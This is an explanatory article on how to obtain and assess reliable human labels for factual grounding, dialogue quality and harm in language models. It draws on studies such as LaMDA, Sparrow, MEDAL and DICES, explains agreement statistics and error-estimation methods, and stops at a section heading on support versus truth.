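# Obtaining reliable human labels for factual grounding and dialogue quality in language models

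## What the labels record, and why they are harder to get than harm labels

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which piece tends to come next. This training favours likely text, which can be false, dull or irrelevant. So the companies and universities that build chatbots from language models pay people to judge the responses. These people are called raters (papers also use annotator, labeller and crowdworker), and each judgment they record is a label. Developers train models on the labels and also use them as the standard for scoring models and automatic checkers.

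Labels for factual grounding record whether a source supports a response's claims about the world. Labels for dialogue quality record whether the response is a good turn in a conversation. Most developers also collect harm labels, which are easier in some ways. Most people recognise a threat when they read one, while very few can say offhand which artists the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne influenced. But how much work a label takes is a separate question from how far raters agree on it.

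### One response, four labels

The Gascoigne example is real. It comes from *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), Google's account of a family of conversational language models with up to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The models are no longer current, but the paper describes the raters' work in enough detail to be worth following closely. It includes a conversation in which one of its authors asked the model about Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft response praised them, expressed a preference for the later work, and ended by claiming that Gascoigne was one of the artists who inspired Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s.

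A harm label records whether a response is unsafe, offensive or otherwise against a safety rule. The draft threatens nobody and gives no dangerous advice, so most raters would presumably pass it. (Google's safety rules did cover misinformation, but misinformation that creates a risk of harm, and it is hard to see whom this would hurt.)

Dialogue quality is how good the response is as a turn in a conversation, for instance whether it is sensible, specific and interesting. The draft would probably do well here too. It answers the question, it is specific to Gascoigne, and its one false sentence, the detail about Miró, is also its most interesting because it makes a reader curious.

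Factuality is whether a claim is true, regardless of what is written in a given source. The Miró claim is false, or at least very hard to believe given the dates. The rest of the draft is mostly opinion, and a preference for someone's later work can't be fact-checked.

Groundedness is whether a known source supports the response's claims about the world. The draft is not grounded, because LaMDA's searches found no support for the Miró claim. The final response replaced that claim with the statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture, and linked to a gallery's online catalogue. Attribution is the relation between that statement and the linked page.

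The groundedness and factuality labels agreed on the Miró claim, but they can differ. If a careless exhibition blurb had already contained the claim, a rater could have correctly attributed the response to that source, and the claim would still have been false. A claim can also be true but ungrounded, such as a neighbour's accurate memory of how Gascoigne worked that nobody ever wrote down. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding in known sources does not guarantee accuracy, but they argue for it because readers who can see a source can judge how far to trust it.

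### Where the labels go

Google fine-tuned LaMDA (trained it further on a small specialised dataset) to predict the labels its raters had given. In use, the model generated several candidate responses and discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where P is the predicted probability of a favourable label. Google also ran these predictors over 2.5 million conversational turns from the original training text, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned the model on them. A systematic blind spot among the raters could therefore affect both the data used for fine-tuning and the choice of responses.

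A reward model learns from human labels to score responses, and developers then train another model to earn high scores. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two reward models for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. The first learned from preference labels, which are judgments that one response is better than another, without singling out a criterion. Raters saw several possible next statements and picked the best. DeepMind fitted the model to give each response a score *s* so that exp(*s*), divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the responses on offer, matched the probability that raters would pick that response. The second estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule somewhere in a conversation. DeepMind then used both to train Sparrow.

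Human labels are also used to score the finished model. Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow's evidence-backed answers were plausible and supported 78% of the time, a figure calculated from raters' answers. Every headline number on LaMDA below was calculated the same way. If the people who grade the finished model resemble the people who labelled its training data, and answer much the same questions, mistakes that both groups make will not show up in the score.

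### What LaMDA's raters had to do

For dialogue quality, Google had crowd raters hold 6,400 conversations with the model, and other crowd raters then labelled each response. Five raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether a response was sensible, specific and interesting, and it received a label if at least three said "yes". If a rater did not find a response sensible, the question about specificity was skipped and the answer defaulted to "no". Google included specificity because sensibleness alone rewards bland responses. A toy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" had scored 70% on sensibleness, better than some large dialogue models. Google added interestingness once its models were good enough that the other two labels no longer separated adequate answers from satisfying ones. Raters were told to give the lower mark on any of the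 three labels when in doubt.

The harm labels came from 8,000 further conversations, in some of which participants deliberately tried to provoke the model. Before collecting the labels, Google's research team wrote rules covering things like dangerous advice, slurs, financial tips and conspiracy theories, and piloted the task with ten people. Four specialists also labelled 100 conversations as a reference set for checking the crowd's work. Three raters then judged each response, which counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two of them said it didn't break that rule. Of roughly 48,000 labelled responses, about 41,800 counted as safe, and 1,260 were unsafe because of misinformation.

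To label groundedness, Google collected another 4,000 conversations, which participants tried to steer towards requests for information, and used a much longer procedure. The rater first decided whether a turn made any claim about the outside world. Claims about the model's invented persona, such as having baked three cakes last week, did not count because there was nothing to look up. Next the rater said whether they already knew the claim to be true. If three raters all did, Google treated it as common knowledge and asked for no source, so a popular myth could pass if all three believed it. For any other claim, the rater wrote search queries, read the results, and rewrote the model's response to fit what the sources supported, adding web addresses where the material came from the open web. Google then trained LaMDA to imitate the queries and the rewriting. For testing, three raters checked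 each of 784 responses, and Google used the majority judgement.

A quality rater reads the exchange and reports a reaction, while a harm rater reads it and applies a written rule. A groundedness rater has to notice that something needs checking, think of a search that would settle it, judge the results, and, in LaMDA's case, write a better answer. This work is closer to fact-checking than to answering a survey, and it is the only one of the three jobs that produces more than a verdict.

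The jobs overlapped, though. Google told the quality raters to mark a response as not making sense if anything in it seemed off, including if it was "factually wrong". The safety rules covered theories that are demonstrably false. In the groundedness test, raters with a search tool judged whether the response was "factually correct", which is a question about factuality more than about any one source. This overlap may help to explain why around two thirds of the gain in groundedness came before the groundedness labels were added. The largest model scored 57.9% before any fine-tuning, 67.9% after fine-tuning on the quality and safety labels alone, and 73.2% once the groundedness data was added. Thoppilan and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but raters who penalise obvious errors as not making sense are plausibly already doing some fact-checking.

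The other scores rose too: sensibleness from 80.2% to 92.3%, specificity from 49.8% to 79%, interestingness from 15.8% to 25.7%, and safety from 88% to 95.2%. But the paper has no figures on how often raters agreed on any of the labels. Google acknowledges in the discussion section that it did not examine patterns of disagreement and made only limited efforts to compare the crowd's labels with experts'. The paper therefore shows how much more work a grounding label takes, but not which label is more reliable.

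### Where the difficulty comes from

Groundedness labels are harder to get partly because they take more work. Google's instructions for the groundedness test required raters to verify "each and every factual claim" with a search tool, so the work grows with the number of claims, and long, informative answers take the most work to label.

The evidence also lies outside the text in front of the rater, so someone has to find it. The Gascoigne search is a typical example of how this goes wrong. The model's query paired the two artists' names, and the results described Gascoigne's late start and her flower arranging but contained nothing on Miró. That is enough to call the claim unsupported, but not to refute it. To refute it, a rater has to think to ask when each artist was working, then look up both sets of dates. A rater who stops after the first search could defensibly give a different label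 from one who continues. People need search tools as much as models do. When Google had crowd raters write responses themselves, they made well-supported claims at a higher rate with search than without it.

DeepMind tried to reduce this work by having the system search instead of the rater. Sparrow displayed a fragment of up to 500 characters from a web page beside its answer, and raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the fragment supported it. But this limited their judgment to what the system retrieved, and they still needed background knowledge. Glaese and colleagues remark that raters often lack the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement is faithful to its evidence.

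Facts also change. The LaMDA paper gives the example of a response saying that the tennis player Rafael Nadal is 31, which was once right but was wrong by the time the paper was written. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) collected human labels on chatbot conversations in six languages. In one of the German conversations, the chatbot recommended the weather app Dark Sky, and the rater marked this as non-factual because the app no longer operates. A few years earlier, the same sentence would have been labelled factual. Factuality labels therefore need a date, which labels for rudeness mostly do not.

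A response can contain one false claim among several true ones. Asked about Yuri Gagarin, LaMDA generated two correct denials that he had landed on the moon and, a few turns later, a false claim that he had brought back rock samples from it. Under Google's rule, a single wrong item made the whole response incorrect, so a rater could reject a response after finding one error but had to check every claim before accepting it. A rater who judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, will accept a response containing five true claims only about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Harm labels have the same structure, because one slur makes an otherwise polite answer harmful, but a rater can usually spot the slur by reading.

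Dialogue quality labels avoid these problems but have a worse one, because there is no outside fact to check them against. If three of five raters find a response interesting, it counts as interesting in the dataset, and there is no further standard by which the other two are wrong. One of LaMDA's results is a small sign of how loose these labels are. Google asked crowd raters to write interesting responses as a human baseline, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than they did. Thoppilan and colleagues caution against reading much into this, since the writers had little training and no incentive to do well, and what one rater thinks is interesting may not interest the others.

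### Are harm labels really easier?

The most direct way to compare the difficulty of harm and factuality labels is to have the same people label the same responses for both. The Sparrow study doesn't provide this comparison. Raters judged rule-breaking in conversations where they were trying to make Sparrow break a particular rule, and they judged evidence in a separate task where they compared possible answers. Many of the raters who compared answers had never done the rule task. The study does show that a response can be supported by evidence and still break a rule, because Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical or financial answers, and even stereotyping opinions.

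Mendonça and colleagues come much closer to the test. They selected 600 conversations between chatbots and a simulated user, 100 in each of six languages. Professionals in linguistics and computational linguistics marked each conversation for eight possible faults, including "unsafe" and "non-factual". English, Chinese, French and Portuguese had two raters each, while German and Spanish had one. The paper reports agreement above 95% for both labels, which is correct as an average across the four languages with two raters. The table gives some of the detail. The first number in each cell is the share of conversations on which the two raters gave the same answer. The second is Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

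| Fault | English | Chinese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 94% / 0.74 | 96% / 0.83 | 96% / 0.80 | 95% / 0.84 |
| Unsafe | 95% / 0.64 | 98% / 0.82 | 96% / 0.58 | 93% / 0.55 |
| Lacks empathy | 91% / 0.48 | 94% / 0.54 | 97% / 0.39 | 90% / 0.39 |
| Irrelevant | 79% / 0.45 | 77% / 0.32 | 92% / 0.39 | 82% / 0.26 |
| Repetitive | 76% / 0.28 | 85% / 0.40 | 97% / 0.39 | 74% / 0.29 |

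On the raw percentages harm and factuality tie. Once chance is out of the way, factuality comes out ahead in all four languages, though only by a hair in Chinese. The correction matters because most conversations do not have a given fault, and two raters who habitually tick "no" will agree nearly all the time without having noticed anything. (The French figures for empathy are the plainest case.)

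This result counts against the view that harm is the easier label, but it is narrow. The raters were professionals and could look things up. The chatbots were told to keep to a sentence or two of casual chat, so there were few claims to check and probably few hard ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had screened the conversations, so the set leans towards faults that a language model can detect, and those may well be the obvious ones. Mendonça and colleagues chose not to compute confidence intervals because they had only 100 conversations per language and few faults of any one kind. Their scheme also defines "non-factual" as contradicting publicly verifiable facts, so no rater had to decide whether a particular document supported a particular sentence. Finally, two raters can agree because they missed the same error, as they would if both let the Miró claim pass.

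The best evidence of problems with harm labels comes from LaMDA's own conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 adversarial conversations. They recruited the raters for balance across age and ethnic groups, then dropped 19 for careless work. This left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets. Raters answered sixteen questions about possible harms, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe. In-house trust and safety specialists also labelled the conversations.

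The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. These figures don't show whether the crowd missed things that the experts saw or the experts held to a stricter standard than ordinary users do. Agreement among raters also varied by race or ethnicity. Latine raters agreed with each other more than any other group did on one measure, and White raters did on two others.

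The 34% disagreement here and the 95% agreement in MEDAL don't show that harm is the harder label, because the conversations were so different. Aroyo and colleagues chose conversations that people had steered towards trouble, and selected them so that about half had already been labelled unsafe, whereas the MEDAL chats were mostly amiable. Nobody seems to have had 104 raters label a comparable set of disputed factual claims. DICES does show that people don't simply recognise harm when they see it. That also matters for LaMDA's rule of two raters out of three. If 40% of a large pool would call a conversation unsafe, three raters drawn at random from that pool would produce an unsafe majority about 35% of the time, so the label in the dataset would depend largely on who was working that day.

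The harm task in DICES also asked raters whether the conversation contained demonstrably false or outdated theories, which LaMDA's safety rules had also covered. When a safety policy includes misinformation, part of the harm label is a factual label and needs the same checking. DeepMind avoided some of this checking by how it wrote Sparrow's rules. Its example of a misinformation rule bans offering financial advice, and a rater can recognize a breach without knowing whether the advice is sound.

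Grounding labels therefore take more work than harm labels. A harm rater normally needs only the conversation and the rule, both already on the screen, though the median in DICES was still two minutes per conversation. A grounding rater has to find the evidence or rely on someone else's search. The evidence does not support a general claim that raters agree less on grounding, since in the one study with both labels on the same conversations, agreement on the factual label was at least as high. The disagreements also differ in kind, because raters who differ over Miró can look up the dates, while raters who differ over whether a joke demeans a group may have nothing to look up. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

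Raters do agree more about harm than about dialogue quality. In all four languages, MEDAL's raters agreed more, after correction for chance, on whether a chatbot was "unsafe" than on whether it lacked empathy, repeated itself or wandered off the subject. Mendonça and colleagues interviewed several of the raters afterwards and attributed the remaining disagreements to differences of personal opinion.

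## Measuring whether raters agree and whether they are right

The French raters in MEDAL had 97% agreement on empathy but an alpha of 0.39. Similar gaps are likely with grounding labels, because false claims are fairly rare in a decent model's output.

In an invented example, two raters, A and B, check the same 1,000 claims and flag any that the source doesn't support.

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
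| A flags | 20 | 30 |
| A passes | 30 | 920 |

### Four statistics from one table

Percent agreement is the share of items on which both raters give the same label, here (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 94%. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If B had picked 50 claims at random, the two raters would still have agreed about 90% of the time.

The other three statistics subtract an estimate of chance agreement. Each equals (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate Pe.

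Cohen's kappa assumes that a rater who guesses still flags claims at their usual rate. A and B each flag 5% of claims, so by chance they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 of the claims and both pass 0.95 × 0.95. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is the sum of these, 0.905. Their observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

Textbooks usually write Krippendorff's alpha as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Here Do is 0.06. De is about 0.095, because about 9.5% of pairs drawn at random from all 2,000 labels would differ, so alpha is also about 0.37. Alpha pools the raters' labels, while kappa uses each rater's own rate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls the two equivalent for a pair of raters with no missing labels, but that is only roughly true, and only when both raters flag about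 equally often. If A had flagged 80 claims and B had flagged just 20 of those 80, alpha would be unchanged, but kappa would rise to 0.38 because one rater was stricter than the other. Alpha's main advantage is that it can handle missing labels, larger groups of raters and graded scales.

Gwet's AC1 is instead based on the assumption that raters guess only on items they find hard. Under its formula, a lopsided set of labels implies that few items were hard. For K possible labels, Pe is the sum of π(1 − π) over all the labels, divided by K − 1, where π is each label's average share. Pe can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out. Here it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, and AC1 is about 0.93.

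So kappa estimates chance agreement at 90.5%, and AC1 estimates it at 9.5%. With two labels and equal flagging rates, these estimates always add up to 100%, so the gap between the statistics widens as errors become rarer. If A and B had each flagged half the claims, with the same 60 disagreements, both formulas would put chance agreement at 50% and all three statistics would equal 0.88.

Many readers interpret such numbers with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". A and B fall into both categories, depending on the statistic. Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale does not apply to AC1.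 Readers cannot tell which team's raters agreed more by comparing a kappa of 0.6 in one paper with an AC1 of 0.8 in another. Comparing two kappas can also mislead if errors were much more common in one set of claims than in the other.

### Which figure to believe

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, where their raters read research papers on natural language processing (NLP) and recorded how each paper had collected its labels. When the question was whether a paper gave its raters' nation of origin, the answers matched on 88.7% of 71 labelling tasks, but alpha was −0.05. (A group of medical raters had a similar result, with 85% agreement and a very low alpha.) The nation-of-origin figures fit a table in which both readings were "no" on 63 tasks and the two disagreed on the other 8, so they never agreed on a "yes". Kunilovskaya and colleagues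 attribute the negative alpha to the scarcity of positive cases and warn against reading it as real disagreement. That is fair, but the figures don't show that the raters could find the same positive cases. AC1 for that table would be 0.87, which is misleadingly high.

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) evaluates reliability statistics using an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online, and the researchers resampled their answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgments. They had set the lengths so that anyone who guessed would be choosing between the two longest bars and would be right about half the time. Two people who were both guessing would therefore agree on the right answer about as often as on the wrong one, so the researchers doubled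 the number of shared wrong answers to calculate lucky agreement. They subtracted this from total agreement to get a true reliability to test the statistics against.

In the sessions where 99% of the answers fell in one category, true reliability was about 0.56, while kappa averaged 0.04, AC1 0.62 and percent agreement 0.69. Over all sessions, percent agreement tracked true reliability best, AC1 came second, and kappa and alpha tied for last.

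This is a problem for kappa and alpha, but it doesn't settle the matter for fact-checking. The imbalance seems to have come from the resampling. If so, no rater sat through hundreds of near-identical answers and started ticking the common one out of habit. A person checking claims that are 95% sound can easily do that, and AC1 would count the resulting run of "passes" as a sign of an easy task. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports a more general objection from Vach and Gerke, that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and doesn't repair the original measurement.

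The simplest remedy is to print the four counts, so that readers can compute any of these statistics. They can also compute how often one rater flags a claim that the other has flagged, which is plainer and matters more when errors are rare. Here it is only 40%. James also asks for confidence intervals. With only 20 shared flags, a 95% interval for the kappa of 0.37 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.49.

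All these figures describe individual raters. Most datasets combine several labels per item, but *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) points out that researchers still report agreement between individuals, which understates how reproducible the combined labels are. Raters can also rank whole systems correctly even when their agreement on single items is low.

### Comparing two groups of raters

Members of a group can agree with each other because they share a habit or a background. Checking for this requires giving the same items to a second group. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) extends Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between two groups. Like kappa, the extended statistic, κx, is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, but each pair of labels takes one label from each group. Observed disagreement comes from pairs on the same item, and expected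 disagreement from pairs across all items.

Wong and colleagues tried it on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, collected in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur with the same clips and form. For "sadness", kappa was 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest, and κx between the two was 0.47, so raters agreed across the cities almost as much as within them. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, and κx between them was −0.03. Raters within each city agreed fairly well on which faces looked contented, but there was no detectable agreement between the two cities, and labels from only one of them would not have revealed this.

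A low κx can also mean that raters in both groups disagree among themselves. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing κx by the square root of the product of the two internal kappas. "Awe" had a κx of just 0.08 between Mexico City and Budapest, but the internal kappas were both about 0.12, and the corrected value is 0.69. The two groups were similar, and similarly unsure. (Dividing by numbers that small makes the result jumpy, and the paper leaves confidence intervals to future work.)

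For grounding labels, the useful second group is one the developer trusts, such as professional fact-checkers. Wong and colleagues suggest having it relabel a random part of the crowd's items. If the crowd agrees internally far more than the trusted group does, the crowd may be colluding or following instructions that are too simple. If both groups are equally consistent but κx is low, they have probably understood the question differently. Wong and colleagues studied labels of facial expressions, which is a very different task from checking claims, and they say the statistic still needs testing where one label is very rare.

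### Estimating the errors nobody flagged

The 920 claims that A and B both passed presumably contain some errors too. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies the same method to two people looking for papers to include in a literature survey.

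Rater B flagged 20 of the 50 claims that rater A flagged, or 40%. If B catches 40% of all errors, then B's 50 flags are 40% of the total, which makes the total 125. The formula is to multiply the two raters' counts and divide by the overlap: 50 × 50 / 20 = 125. Together the raters found 80 errors, which leaves 45 among the claims that both passed.

The calculation assumes that every flag is a real error. If 10 of the 30 claims that each rater flagged alone were false alarms, each rater's count falls to 40, the overlap stays at 20, and the estimate falls to 80. The calculation also assumes that the set of errors stays fixed while the raters work and that they work independently. Raters who discuss the claims will flag more of the same ones, which makes the estimate too low.

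The assumption most likely to fail for factual claims is that a given rater is equally likely to catch every error. Some errors are hard for everyone, as the Miró claim would be for any rater who stopped after one search. Suppose A and B would each catch 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. About 27 easy errors and 286 hard ones would then produce the same table, and the true total would be around 310, not 125. Errors that neither rater could catch do not affect the table. When the same errors are hard for both raters, the estimate is too low, so 125 is best treated as a rough minimum, provided the flagged claims are really errors.

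Other formulas give different estimates. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) uses an estimator that biologists developed for counting species, based on how many errors only one rater flagged. In the example, 60 of the 100 flags were on claims that nobody else flagged, so the raters are estimated to have found only 40% of the errors. They flagged 80 distinct errors, which gives an estimated total of 80 / 0.4 = 200. The method is meant for large crowds, so that figure deserves little weight with two raters. According to the paper, no single estimator works well in every setting.

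### Testing raters on known answers

Suppose there are truly 125 errors and every flag marks one of them. Rater A then labelled 92.5% of the claims correctly but missed 60% of the errors. Someone who marked every claim correct without reading it would have been right 87.5% of the time. Accuracy, like percent agreement, looks good when errors are rare, so it helps to report recall (the share of real errors flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are real errors).

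Agreement cannot substitute for either, because a mistake that both raters share is counted in the 920 and raises every agreement statistic. James notes more generally that raters may consistently measure the wrong thing, and that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

To measure accuracy, a developer needs items with known answers. One way to get them is to plant errors by changing a date or swapping a name in claims that a source clearly supports, then mixing the altered claims into the ordinary work without telling the raters. A rater who catches 35 of 50 planted errors has a recall of 70%, though with so few items the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. The developer also has to include unaltered claims to measure false alarms. If the same rater wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, then a batch of 1,000 claims with 50 real errors will produce about 35 correct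 flags and 19 false ones, a precision of 65%.

Planting known errors in responses shows what share of them a rater catches, but this share reflects the rater's usual performance only if planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones. A swapped date is probably easier to notice than a subtle overstatement of what a source says, so recall on planted errors may overstate how well a rater catches natural ones. The alternative is to use real responses that specialists have already checked at length, much as Google had specialists label 100 conversations before it judged its crowd workers' safety labels. Real responses are more realistic tests, but a rater who spots an error the specialists missed will be marked wrong.

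Neither check suits dialogue quality very well. Wong and colleagues argue that many labelling tasks involve judgment and have no correct answer to check against, so they prefer comparison with a trusted group.

### What wrong reference labels do to a score

Some reference labels, the labels used to score systems, will be wrong. Suppose a system answers yes or no, and a random 10% of the reference labels are wrong. The system scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time therefore scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. One that is right 85% of the time scores 78%, and a perfect system scores 90%.

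Random labelling errors pull every score towards 50% and shrink the gaps between systems, here from 10 points to 8. The better system still scores higher on average, but telling the two apart takes roughly 1.6 times as many test items. The distortion is worse when false claims are rare. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false and 10% of the labels flip, 140 claims are labelled false, 45 correctly and 95 wrongly. A perfect checker would then appear to find only 45 of 140 errors, a recall of 32%.

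However, raters' mistakes cluster on claims that are hard to check rather than occurring at random, and a system may fail on the same claims. Take the two systems again, with 10% of the labels wrong. If the weaker system makes all of the raters' mistakes and the stronger one makes none of them, the weaker scores 95% and the stronger 85%, which reverses their ranking. Collecting more items of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. This case is extreme, but a system trained on labels from the same raters will tend to repeat their mistakes. Using A and B's labels as the reference would also understate the precision of a perfect checker. It would flag all 125 errors, but the reference labels would mark only 80 of them, so its precision would appear to be 64%.

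*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines tests in which systems turn questions into database queries. Correcting the test items changed 26 answers by a system called CHESS from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. For another system, SFT CodeS-15B, the counts were 9 and 3. On three questions, the same correction helped CHESS and hurt SFT CodeS-15B. The rankings before and after correction were only weakly related.

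The effect looks milder for fact-checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared ten models that judge whether a source supports a claim, before and after correcting the labels and removing ambiguous items. Four models with similar scores changed places in the ranking. On the ambiguous items alone, the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked ahead of OpenAI's much more capable o1. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found many wrong labels in four datasets on factual consistency and reported that models scored considerably higher after correction. But language models had picked out the suspect labels by disagreeing with them. Such a search will mostly find corrections in the models' favour, so the size of the gain is hard to trust.

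### What papers disclose

Readers can make few of these checks unless a paper describes how it got its labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues surveyed 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. They used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro to extract the details. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model agreed about as closely with labels that people had settled by discussion as two people agreed with each other (alpha 0.61 against 0.59).

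Papers report where the raters came from for 90.4% of tasks and how expert they were for 86.5%. But only 34.1% of tasks came with guidelines complete enough to repeat the work, and papers mention training the raters for only 18.7%.

Papers gave no agreement statistic for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) in 2018–2021 and for 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) in 2022–2025. Some of those tasks had only one rater, so agreement could not be computed. In the later period, researchers used alpha, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa (a version for larger groups of raters) about equally often, which makes their papers hard to compare. AC1 was too rare to get its own category.

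Disclosure has improved. The share of tasks with usable guidelines roughly doubled between the two periods, from 20% to 40%, though overall progress slowed after 2022, when the conferences introduced a reporting checklist. Some of these numbers are uncertain. Two people deciding whether a paper had released usable guidelines agreed only 66% of the time, with an alpha of 0.33, and researchers may have trained their raters without mentioning it in the paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found papers through keywords such as "human evaluation", which probably favours work by researchers who take labelling seriously. Papers consistently disclosed less when raters evaluated a model's output than when they helped build a dataset.

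## Writing the question for factual grounding

Two raters can compare the same response with the same source and label it differently because they understand the question differently. Hiring better raters won't fix that. The question's writer has to decide where raters look for evidence, how much of the response they judge at a time, and which answers they can choose from.

### A supplied source or the open web

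LaMDA's raters searched the web themselves. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) warn in *Attributed Question Answering* that this burdens raters heavily and may be unworkable. The older method was to compare the system's answer with a list of accepted answers written beforehand. That is cheap, but it tends to undercount good answers, because people word the same answer differently, read the question differently or disagree about the answer.

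Bohnet and colleagues had each system return a passage with its answer. Raters judged whether the passage supported the answer, and a system's score was the share of test questions for which most raters said it did. Because all the raters read the same text, their labels don't depend on how well they search.

Giving raters only a source passage narrows what their labels measure. They can judge whether the passage supports an answer, but they may need a search engine to find out that the answer is wrong. Developers should supply the source if they want to know whether their system's citations support its answers, but they have to pay someone to search if they want to know whether those answers are true.

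### The "According to P, s" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition of the narrower question, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s".

This only works if s makes sense by itself. In the paper's main example, a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can test that reply as it stands, because it leaves out who "he" is and when he was 25. The rater has to replace it with what it means in context, namely that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall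 Music* came out. (Linguists call this fuller version an explicature.)

The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so "According to the paragraph, George Harrison was 25" passes. The definition also specifies a time, because a rater can't check "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" against his date of death without knowing when the system wrote it.

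How much a rater may infer is harder to specify. Suppose a source lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a response gives the trilogy's total as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater must already know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. This helps, but people still differ in what they count as an assumption.

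The raters answered two questions. They first saw the response and any earlier conversation, without the source, and said whether they could understand all the information in the response. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it fully supported that information. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial. People tend to fill in what a speaker leaves unclear, so a rater who has already read the source will use it to interpret a vague pronoun that would have confused the user.

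Raters judge attribution only for responses they can understand, so readers need both the clarity and attribution scores. On one set of questions, raters could understand only 43% of the answers from a small model without task-specific training, compared with 99% from a trained version of it. Among the answers they understood, they rated 82.6% of the untrained model's and 87.9% of the trained model's as attributable. The share of all answers that were both clear and attributable was therefore about 36% for the untrained model and 87% for the trained one.

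Nine trained, full-time raters in Hyderabad labeled the outputs, with five judging each item. The table shows their agreement on four kinds of output, first as the share of pairs of labels that matched and then as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Task | Understandable? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 96% / 0.91 | 89% / 0.76 |
| Chat based on Wikipedia | 93% / 0.60 | 88% / 0.79 |
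| News summaries | 80% / 0.46 | 89% / 0.69 |
| Sentences describing a table | 95% / 0.84 | 92% / 0.74 |

Agreement on support was respectable throughout. By alpha, it was lowest for news summaries, which were longer and required annotators to read whole articles. By the end of the study, annotators still took over four minutes to rate a summary, compared with 73 seconds for a conversational reply. Alpha was low for whether summaries were understandable, probably because people who write news highlights often assume that the reader has seen the headline.

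The labels also tracked what they were meant to measure. When Rashkin and colleagues tested models that were not given the source document, the share of answers labeled both clear and attributable fell to about 15%.

Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the researchers labelled 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries and settled their differences by discussion. On support, individual raters matched the experts' labels 78% of the time for the answers (alpha 0.54) and 86% for the summaries (alpha 0.61). The experts were generally stricter. One answer concerned a charity that John Mayer founded. The document gave only his surname where it named the founder, but his full name appeared later, in a line about the charity's auctions. The raters accepted the answer and the experts did not. It is hard to call either judgement a mistake, because the question left open whether a surname is enough.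 Rashkin and colleagues eventually wrote rules for names and places, and anyone who reuses their question will have to write some too.

### Supported is not the same as true

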